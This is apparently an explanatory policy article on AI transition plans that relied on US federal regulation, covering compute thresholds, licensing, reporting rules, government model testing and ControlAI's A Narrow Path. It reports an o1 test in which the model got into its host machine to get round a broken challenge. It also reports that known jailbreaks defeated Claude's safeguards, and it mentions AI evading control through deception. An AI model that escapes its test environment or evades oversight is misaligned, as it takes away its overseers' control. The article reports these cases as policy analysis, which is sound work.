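# AI transition plans that relied on US federal regulation of frontier developers

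## Federal powers over frontier AI in 2023 and 2024

AI transition plans are proposals for getting safely through the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several groups published such plans between 2024 and 2026, focusing mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of those companies are American, so most of the plans assigned the US federal government tasks that nobody else could easily do.

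The plans include *A Narrow Path* (October 2024), which combines licences, prohibitions and a treaty, and *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), which relies on legal liability and caps on computing power. *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario of the next few years, features a federal oversight committee and a deal with China. The plans also include an international agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, drafted in November 2025, and the requests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made to Congress from 2024 to 2026. Together, they called for the federal government to license developers, require evaluations of their models, collect reports on their computing power, and lead a treaty. Such plans rest on a federal premise, the assumption that the federal government will use binding power over frontier developers or lead a treaty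 that does.

That assumption was fairly natural at the time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says safety was "top of mind" for many policymakers and developers in 2023. By late 2024, federal officials had begun some work on each task except licensing, which senators had only discussed.

### Training compute and thresholds

Most rules for frontier AI start with training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. A developer would need about 530,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week to reach 10^26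 FLOP, the figure US officials chose.

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP, or a hardware speed, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use the number of training operations as a proxy for danger mainly because it lets them identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, easily if imperfectly. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, so a company that trains with less to escape the rule usually ends up with a weaker one.

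Compute is still a crude proxy for ability. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in large training runs was also growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to go from the European threshold to the American one in about 20 months. They conclude that regulators should use a threshold as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then base the developer's obligations on closer testing.

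### Licensing

Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it, as with the sale of new drugs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, distinguishes a licence to deploy a frontier model widely from a licence to develop one. Deployment licences resemble those in other high-risk industries. The case for development licences is that a model can be stolen or leaked before it is deployed. The paper reserves both kinds for the highest-risk activities and warns that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

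On May 16, 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" (*ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2023). The law firm Pillsbury counted Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a federal AI agency.

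In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined a federal licensing system in the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents. Developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models (its example was GPT-4) would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. The framework set no compute threshold and did not specify how large the body should be or how fast it must decide. Congress never enacted it, and federal licensing of frontier AI got no further in 2023 or 2024.

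### Compute reporting

Compute reporting is a duty to tell the government about large training runs or computing clusters. It was the furthest advanced of the four tasks, and it did not require action by Congress. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government on a continuing basis. These are broadly applicable models that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

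Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs) and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duty covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences;
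- any cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at the threshold speed, equivalent to about 320,000 A100 chips, would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their theoretical maximum.

Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Commerce used only the Act's narrow power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the link to defense in a proposed rule, the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity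 software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the models, how reliable they were and how well their owners protected them. This was a reasonable argument for collecting information, but the power to collect it did not let Commerce block a training run. Whether a president can use the DPA to restrict AI is a separate dispute, which reached a critical point in 2026.

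Biden used another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), to cover foreign customers of US cloud companies. IEEPA lets the president restrict certain transactions after declaring an emergency. Biden used it to tell the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring the companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking.

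BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. The September 2024 proposal would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter of any covered training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. Companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties, as Hinckley Allen, another law firm, pointed out. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster sit in a single data center, so a company could no longer avoid the requirement by splitting its machines between two sites.

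BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, and that the training threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the system mainly applied to the next generation of models. But *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists red-team results, training plans and large clusters among the things that developers had disclosed. The system's legal basis was weak, because the quarterly rule was still a proposal at the end of 2024 and everything else depended on an executive order that the next president could cancel alone. Donald Trump had revoked the order by the end of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

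### Independent evaluation

Independent evaluation is testing or review of a model and its safeguards by a body other than its developer. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute for this purpose in the week of Biden's order. The institute was placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and its job was to help develop testing standards and to evaluate the most advanced models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

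The US AI Safety Institute could not compel developers to hand over their models, so it sought voluntary access. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. These were memoranda of understanding and were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

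The first test under them came that autumn. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the institute and its British counterpart tested the model's biological, hacking and software skills, and then its safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. On biology questions it mostly scored well below human experts, but with access to bioinformatics tools it sometimes beat them. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, got past the safeguards in most cases in the version that the US institute tested.

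Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on October 22, 2024. The testers called their results preliminary because of limited time and resources, and said that the safeguard tests could not on their own determine the model's risks. The tests set no passing standard, and the US institute had no authority to block a release whatever the results. The two institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 model in the same way, NIST reported.

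Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions an independent assessment of the same Claude model by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. This matters for plans that need outside testing, but not necessarily by a federal agency.

### Leading a treaty

Biden's 2023 order also committed the administration to promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The May 2023 hearing had included calls for a stronger measure, an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

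In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the Department of Commerce announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes, with a first meeting in San Francisco that November. The network was meant to share technical information and move toward compatible tests. Leading AI companies also signed voluntary safety commitments at the summit. No government had proposed a treaty to limit the training of frontier models, and the network was far from one. But it gave officials in several countries a reason to discuss how to measure whether a model is dangerous, and any such treaty would need a way to do that.

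### Existing law and preemption

Federal powers over frontier AI in 2023 and 2024 did not rest on an AI statute. As late as June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law establishing broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills that mentioned AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defense bills. There was still no federal law establishing broad authority over AI in January 2026, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

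Some people thought agencies could do a good deal without a new law. Axios (2024) described a report from two advocacy groups that urged regulators to examine the powers they already had, including the DPA, IEEPA and conditions on federal grants. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock make a related case in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build up reporting, testing and expertise now and leave most decisions about regulation until later, because institutions take years to build and may not be ready if work starts only when the danger is clear. The federal arrangements of 2024 look a lot like what they recommend, but one administration could easily dismantle them, so the next could not rely on having them.

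State law was the obvious alternative, but Congress could override it through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. If California required outside audits of frontier models and Congress then reserved AI safety rules to the federal government by law, the California requirement would lapse, even if Congress had put nothing in its place. For frontier developers, preemption was mostly hypothetical in 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the most ambitious state bill, S.B. 1047, that September. Preemption had become a practical matter by mid-2025, when Congress debated and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

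### Testing a plan step by step

Parts of a plan can still work when the federal government declines one of its tasks, so it is fairer to judge each step separately by asking who must act, under what authority, and whether another actor could achieve the same effect. A step works if the intended actor has the authority and is using it, or if another actor can do the job equally well. It partly works if a substitute can do only some of the job, and otherwise it fails.

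A plan in late 2024 might have called for an outside body to test every frontier model before release. The AI Safety Institute could do this, but its authority came from two non-binding memoranda. The British institute and METR could also test models, but only with the developer's consent. Testing would therefore have covered only the developers that agreed to it. If the plan also called for an outside body to block the release of unsafe models, that step would have failed, because no federal agency had the power and neither METR nor the British institute could stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States.

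Private actors could supply some of the information Commerce wanted from compute reporting. Heim and Koessler note that cloud companies can verify how much compute a customer uses without exposing the customer's secrets. This would not help with a developer that owns its data centers.

Plans also differ in what they claim about the federal government's willingness to act, so a federal refusal affects them differently. The scenario in *AI 2027* is a forecast that the government will act, and a refusal proves it wrong. Anthropic's proposals to Congress are requests, which a refusal leaves unmet. MIRI's draft agreement is a specification of what willing governments should do. A refusal does not refute it, because MIRI never said that the government was willing.

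Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman had asked for, and by May 2025 he was telling senators at another hearing to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long" (Fortune, 2025). Neither fact shows whether a licensing agency would have made AI safer. A specification doesn't predict that anyone will carry it out, so it isn't proved wrong when nobody does, but that alone doesn't make it useful. It should also work if a government does adopt it, and preferably include some parts that others can start on without a government.

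## A Narrow Path, October 2024: licences, prohibitions and a treaty

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The paper's premise is that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so a successful attempt to build it would risk human extinction. ControlAI wanted a plan that would prevent any such attempt for at least 20 years and that countries would adopt by agreement, because one country imposing it on the rest would create other dangers. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explained much of the reasoning that month in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

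### Three phases

In Phase 0, Safety, A Narrow Path calls on countries to create national laws and regulators immediately. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing when rival states or rogue groups try to get ahead. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence so that engineers can build transformative AI that stays under human control.

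Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the 20-year figure is partly a "forcing function". It made the authors ask whether their measures would really hold that long. A vaguer goal would have let them settle for measures that help a little. He also thinks governments need the time, because new institutions and a new science are slow to build. He expected superintelligence within three to 15 years, on fairly thin evidence. He based the low end on statements by people in the field, and the high end on the possibility that progress would slow if larger training runs stopped producing gains. The plan doesn't depend much on the date, since the control problem is unsolved either way.

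The main institution of Phase 1 would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would monitor stocks of computing hardware and check that each country runs a licensing system and enforces the Phase 0 rules. Miotti compares AI chips to uranium because they are physical and expensive, they sit in large buildings, and very few companies can make them. The plan would bar developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, to stop those models from spreading freely.

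A separate body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do research too risky for private companies, under military-grade security. It would share what it had proved safe with the countries that signed the treaty. This access is the plan's main incentive for countries that might expect to grow faster outside the treaty.

### The four prohibitions

Phase 0 combines a licensing system with four prohibitions. The prohibitions apply to every model, including those too small to need a licence, because compute is only a proxy for ability.

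**No AIs improving AIs.** Limits on what people may build would achieve little if a permitted system could design a more powerful one at machine speed. ControlAI coined the term "found systems" for AI that developers discover through mathematical optimization instead of writing by hand, so that the rule would not cover ordinary software. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 contributing considerably to the development of GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers or to design chips would be allowed. Courts would decide the cases in between, and many already existed, since Miotti noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were using their own models to speed up their engineers.

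*A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI systems from escaping their environment, because a system that can leave the computers assigned to it can also evade every other safeguard. Miotti's example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which a broken challenge could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the machine hosting the test, started a new copy of the challenge and solved that. It never left the server, but it crossed a boundary that its testers had set. ControlAI would also let the regulator forbid access to outside networks that a developer had authorized but the regulator considered unsafe.

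**No unbounded AIs.** Engineers can say how much weight a bridge will carry before anyone builds it, and ControlAI wants something similar for AI. A developer would need a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system won't use specified dangerous capabilities. This is easy for a program that only reads cancer scans. Miotti thinks it is possible in principle for general systems too, for example if a developer could show that a model had never seen any chemistry and could not work it out from its other training data. (The US version of the proposal contains a slip that reverses this rule, permitting development only if a safety case "cannot be made". A later version corrects it.)

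**No superintelligence.** AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This prohibition is the purpose of the whole plan, but it is also the hardest to enforce directly because no accepted measure of general intelligence exists. Miotti concedes this, and it is why Phase 2 begins with measurement. Until such a measure exists, the plan has to rely mainly on the licences and the other three prohibitions.

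### The US licensing system

The American version of the plan is a policy brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would have Congress turn the AI Safety Institute, which could only test models with their developers' consent, into an independent regulator named the AI Security Institute. This regulator would issue three licences:

- A training licence, for any developer that wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would submit detailed plans for managing risks, including procedures for shutting a system down.
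- A compute licence, for cloud companies and data centers operating above 10^17 FLOP/s. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application licence, for developers building products on a licensed model. They would declare the purpose and the economic sector, and approval would be automatic for products substantially similar to ones already licensed, provided there was no significant gain in capability.

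Commissioners would run the institute, as they do the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them for staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. Fees from the companies could fund the institute, as drug makers' fees partly fund the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI expected the fees to speed up decisions. It was open to housing the regulator in an existing department, but not in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with US companies.

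An expert board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of dangerous models. This shutdown power answers one reader's worry about *A Narrow Path*, that a cloud company or developer might hesitate to switch off its own model in an emergency because it would bear the cost.

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which proposed a similar shutdown power but no licences. It would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), published by Lieu's office. ControlAI endorsed the bill, and its US director, Connor Leahy, said in a statement published by Lieu's office that more work was needed on the risk of extinction.

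LawAI, a legal research group, concludes in its memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that a comprehensive regime for licensing hardware, training and release would almost certainly require new legislation from Congress.

### How the compute limits fit together

A data center at the compute limit performs 10^17 operations a second. It would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach the training limit of 10^25 operations. At a more realistic 40% of its theoretical speed, it would take nearly eight years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need hardware about 12 times faster than the limit, which is roughly 3,700 Nvidia A100 chips at full speed.

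So training a model above the training limit in a reasonable time would require a data center that needs a compute licence. The regulator would hear about a large run from both the developer and the owner of the machines, and if a developer never applied for a licence, its cloud company would still have a duty to check it. This protection is weaker when the developer owns the data center, as the largest developers increasingly do.

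For an unlicensed data center, the 3.2 years also serve as a warning period. Miotti borrows the nuclear idea of breakout time, which is how long it would take to build a bomb after breaking the rules. But he was describing a hard cap on the size of any data center, and ControlAI's US brief has no such cap. A licensed center with 10^20 FLOP/s, the size that Biden's order made reportable, could reach 10^25 FLOP in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. At that scale there is almost no delay, so enforcement would depend entirely on inspection and customer checks.

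A developer could also split its training across ten unlicensed sites, each just below the limit, which together would need only 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that training across distant sites is inefficient because the connections are slow, and that governments would have to watch for it and punish it. That is reasonable, but the US brief has no rule for counting multiple sites together.

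ControlAI's thresholds are also 10 times lower than the federal ones of the time for training and 1,000 times lower for data centers. About 320 A100s would require a compute licence, so the rule would cover many operators with no interest in frontier AI. The training licence would also cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The European Union uses the same training threshold, but ControlAI would make developers wait for permission. MIRI's draft agreement set even lower thresholds a year later.

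### Versions for other governments

A second version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is written for any country. It has the same thresholds, licences and prohibitions, and the same board that can order shutdowns. It leaves out the bipartisan commission and the fees, which follow American models. It cites in support the promises that governments and companies made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The American version puts more weight on national security and on keeping "the American people" in control.

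The penalties differ more. In the country-agnostic version, the regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. The US brief lists none of these, though it does include the shutdown power. It also adds a requirement that product developers state the sector they are building for. ControlAI added this partly for members of Congress who prefer to regulate AI one sector at a time. It was meant to stop a company from getting approval for a narrow use, such as a medical one, and then selling a dangerous general-purpose model.

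In March 2025 the White House was collecting comments for what became its AI Action Plan. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposes the same licensing system, with much of the text unchanged, but justifies it differently. ControlAI quotes Trump's policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance" and argues that narrow AI tools are enough to achieve it. It writes that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can might be only two to four years away, and that building it would be like building the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

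The treaty changed most between *A Narrow Path* and the 2025 comments. *A Narrow Path* describes a shared system that countries join for mutual safety. The 2025 comments describe "the biggest deal in human history", in which Britain, France, China and others accept American standards and pay "their fair share" of the cost. This was probably the best pitch to that administration, but ControlAI was still asking for an independent agency that could halt the work of companies the White House wanted to go faster. The Action Plan did not adopt the proposal.

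### Objections

Readers of *A Narrow Path* objected most directly to the ban on AIs improving AIs. One argued that the ban covers few dangers that the other prohibitions miss, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the rule applies only to "found systems", meaning those produced by optimization, which it called a very small subset of AI activity. Another reader then asked whether that category includes ChatGPT, whose weights are produced this way. It includes ChatGPT and nearly every other AI system that people now find useful, so the definition exempts little besides conventional software.

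Miotti's requirement that the help be considerable could make the rule narrow, but nobody has said how much help counts as considerable. The ControlAI brief is worded even more broadly. It says that AIs should not improve other AIs, "particularly" those not written by humans. Read literally, that covers handwritten programs as well.

Dropping the rule would have a drawback, though, because of another weakness in the plan. A regulator can't detect better algorithms by monitoring data centers. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a data center just under the compute limit could train a model to match an older 10^25 FLOP one in 116 days instead of 3.2 years, and neither its owner nor the developer would need a licence. AI that does AI research would probably make this happen sooner. The Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have already nearly matched much larger Western models with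 far less training compute.

Miotti accepts that compute is an imperfect measure, and that models like o1, which improve their answers by computing for longer after training, make it a worse one. He would therefore have the regulator treat any model that outperforms human remote workers at their own tasks as if it had crossed the compute threshold. This test would catch an efficient model only once it exists, so it can't replace a licence that a developer needs before training. The regulator would also have to know about the model, and a developer below both limits has no duty to report it.

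Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests another trigger, a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. Such a rule would still cover a big developer whose algorithms improved, but a small company that copied its methods could escape.

Some people object to the treaty on principle, because an international body that decides what everyone on Earth may build sounds authoritarian. Miotti replies that individuals are already forbidden to build nuclear weapons. He also argues that delay would make the problem worse, because once dangerous models have spread to every home, controlling them would take far more surveillance than watching a few large data centers now.

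China is a harder problem, partly because ControlAI wants national regulators to be independent of politics and China's political system offers little room for that. Local officials may also protect a prized AI company from Beijing. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to shield their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI developer with similar protection could train several models below the threshold on grey-market chips and then combine them. As China learns to make its own advanced chips, it also has less to lose from leaving a treaty.

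An agreement is still possible. China's civil nuclear regulators belong to party-led ministries, yet they work with international inspectors, and most accounts describe the system as a success. A revised treaty could therefore require competent regulators whose work outsiders can verify, rather than independent ones. It could also offer the benefits of GUARD from the start, before countries have a reason to leave. Miotti defends the treaty by arguing that states have managed comparable restraint before, with nuclear inspections and bans on biological weapons and human cloning, and that the alternative is one nuclear power trying to force another to stop.

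The argument about chips applies at least as strongly to the United States, which has the strongest AI industry and needs a treaty less than China does to get advanced chips.

### What works without Washington

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out a strategy for countries other than the United States, in which each government first passes the rules at home and then presses for a treaty. The organization tried this in Britain, offering lawmakers a UK version of the brief. In less than three months, more than 20 members of Parliament from several parties backed the campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. That is a good result for a small group, though supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a politician than voting for a licensing law.

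A country acting alone could license the data centers in its territory, including those that American companies rent. It could also require an application licence for products that its residents use, even when the underlying model comes from California. European law already uses market access in a similar way. These steps could keep a dangerous product out of the country and would tell the government something about how its data centers are used, but a developer that disliked the rules could train its next model elsewhere.

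The training licence mostly fails if the United States abstains, because most of the companies that would need one are American and can train at home. Britain could not order OpenAI to stop a training run in Texas. The ban on superintelligence also fails, because one developer in one country is enough to break it, and the 20-year goal fails with it. ControlAI acknowledges that countries "must ultimately agree to enforce international rules".

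An international agency without the United States would have no right to inspect many of the world's largest data centers. Its members would have some leverage, because the most advanced chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Gus Docker, who interviewed Miotti for the Future of Life Institute, suggested that monitoring built into chips might be possible if both companies could be convinced of its value. But it's hard to imagine the Dutch or Taiwanese government using these companies to pressure Washington.

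Phase 2 holds up best because its research could go ahead without a US regulator. Any government or university can fund work on measuring intelligence, and the British AI institute could run Miotti's comparison with remote workers on any model it can access. However, there might not be 20 years to finish the research.

Miotti was still calling for a global ban in February 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders put forward a bill close to Phase 0. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a federal agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Sanders's office also wants the United States to seek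 international agreements against superintelligence, the role ControlAI had hoped Washington would take.

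## What the federal government withdrew in 2025

Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, three months after *A Narrow Path* appeared. By March 2026 his administration had ended compute reporting and given up leading other countries toward common safety rules. It kept model testing and chip export controls in weaker form. Congress had never created a licensing system for it to withdraw.

### Compute reporting

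Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Biden's order is the 59th of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump gave no reason specific to AI there, and his opening paragraph is about diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation.

Trump gave a reason three days later in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder that goal. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had done so.

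President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty for frontier developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security never finalized the quarterly reporting rule it had proposed in September 2024, so nothing replaced the order's requirement.

Trump left the underlying legal powers in place. An executive order can't repeal the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to collect information from developers. In March 2025 Trump notified Congress that the national emergency over malicious hacking, declared in 2015, was still in effect. Biden had relied on that emergency for his instruction about foreign cloud customers. A later president could probably restart both kinds of reporting without a new law, but officials would have missed the training runs in between. A regulator like the one ControlAI proposed would have had to identify developers and their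 training runs itself.

### The administration's reasons

Vice President JD Vance made an early case against safety rules on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the subject of an earlier summit. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

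Vance argued that the people asking for safety regulation were often companies already ahead in the market, so governments should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or those companies. His argument has some force, since OpenAI's chief executive had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, and a large company can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than a small one.

Vance's promise not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students" gives little reason to oppose compute reporting, since BIS estimated that the thresholds covered at most 15 companies. The administration seems to have objected more to the regulation that might follow. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

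The plan's main theme is competition, which it describes as a race for "global dominance" and compares to the space race. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits. On this view, any rule that slows American developers helps China.

ControlAI disagrees with the White House about what a country gains by building very powerful AI first. The White House has a serious argument for speed if people can control such AI, because building it second could put a country at a disadvantage. But if nobody can control it, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. That possibility is the premise of *A Narrow Path*, and the administration's documents don't really address it.

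### Treaty leadership

Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance refused to sign the Paris summit's joint statement. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology's future. Vance still said America wanted partners, and international rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

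The Action Plan turned this into instructions for the State and Commerce Departments, telling them to argue for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The White House complained that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7 and similar bodies had promoted burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape standards. The plan discusses treaty bodies only in connection with export controls, and advises against relying on those bodies alone.

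In December 2025 the State Department did launch a coalition, Pax Silica, but to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is nonbinding (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), so it could not limit what any member trains.

China was meanwhile promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it competes for diplomatic influence but does not substitute for the treaty ControlAI wanted.

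### Testing under a new name

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had too often been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations." CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government, and it would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of their models.

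MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the changes to the US AI Safety Institute as a continuation of its core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, instead saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness.

MacKenzie is right about the method. Like CAISI, the old institute could not compel a developer to hand over a model, and its first tests had covered biology and hacking, which stayed on CAISI's list. Carvao describes the mission more accurately. In 2024 the institute was helping to build an international network for compatible safety tests. CAISI's international job was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It also did more work comparing American models with foreign ones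 and looking for hidden flaws in the foreign models.

Lutnick's most important change for the transition plans was probably telling CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while Biden's order had also named AI that evades human control through deception. Lutnick's list isn't exhaustive, so CAISI could still study loss of control. But nobody can demonstrate the dangers of superintelligence before it exists, so a plan to prevent it requires action based on weaker evidence.

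The Action Plan took some risks more seriously than Vance's speech suggests. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. The plan told CAISI to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, and told federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. It also justified testing in terms of the AI race, on the grounds that American models are ahead and adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers.

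The plan also called for research on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its outputs), control and robustness. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the plan justifies this research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. LawAI thought the interpretability proposals would be useful for frontier security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* identifies six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risks.

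In biosecurity the White House went further and asked for binding rules. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and this requirement would be enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found no new government-wide system of this kind by late August 2026.

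The White House asked for nothing comparable from frontier developers. It wrote that the decision to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer". *A Narrow Path* would deny developers that choice for the most dangerous models. CAISI kept working, and by August 2026 it had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The Wilson Center could not find public evidence of how other agencies used the results.

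### Export controls

The administration's arguments about China supported some controls, most clearly export restrictions on advanced chips. Vance promised in Paris to protect American chips from theft and misuse. The Action Plan proposed stricter enforcement and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

It also suggested using location-verification features on advanced chips to make sure the chips were not in "countries of concern". A future treaty could use the same technology, because inspectors would need to know where the world's chips are. Inspectors would need another way to find out what the chips were being used to train.

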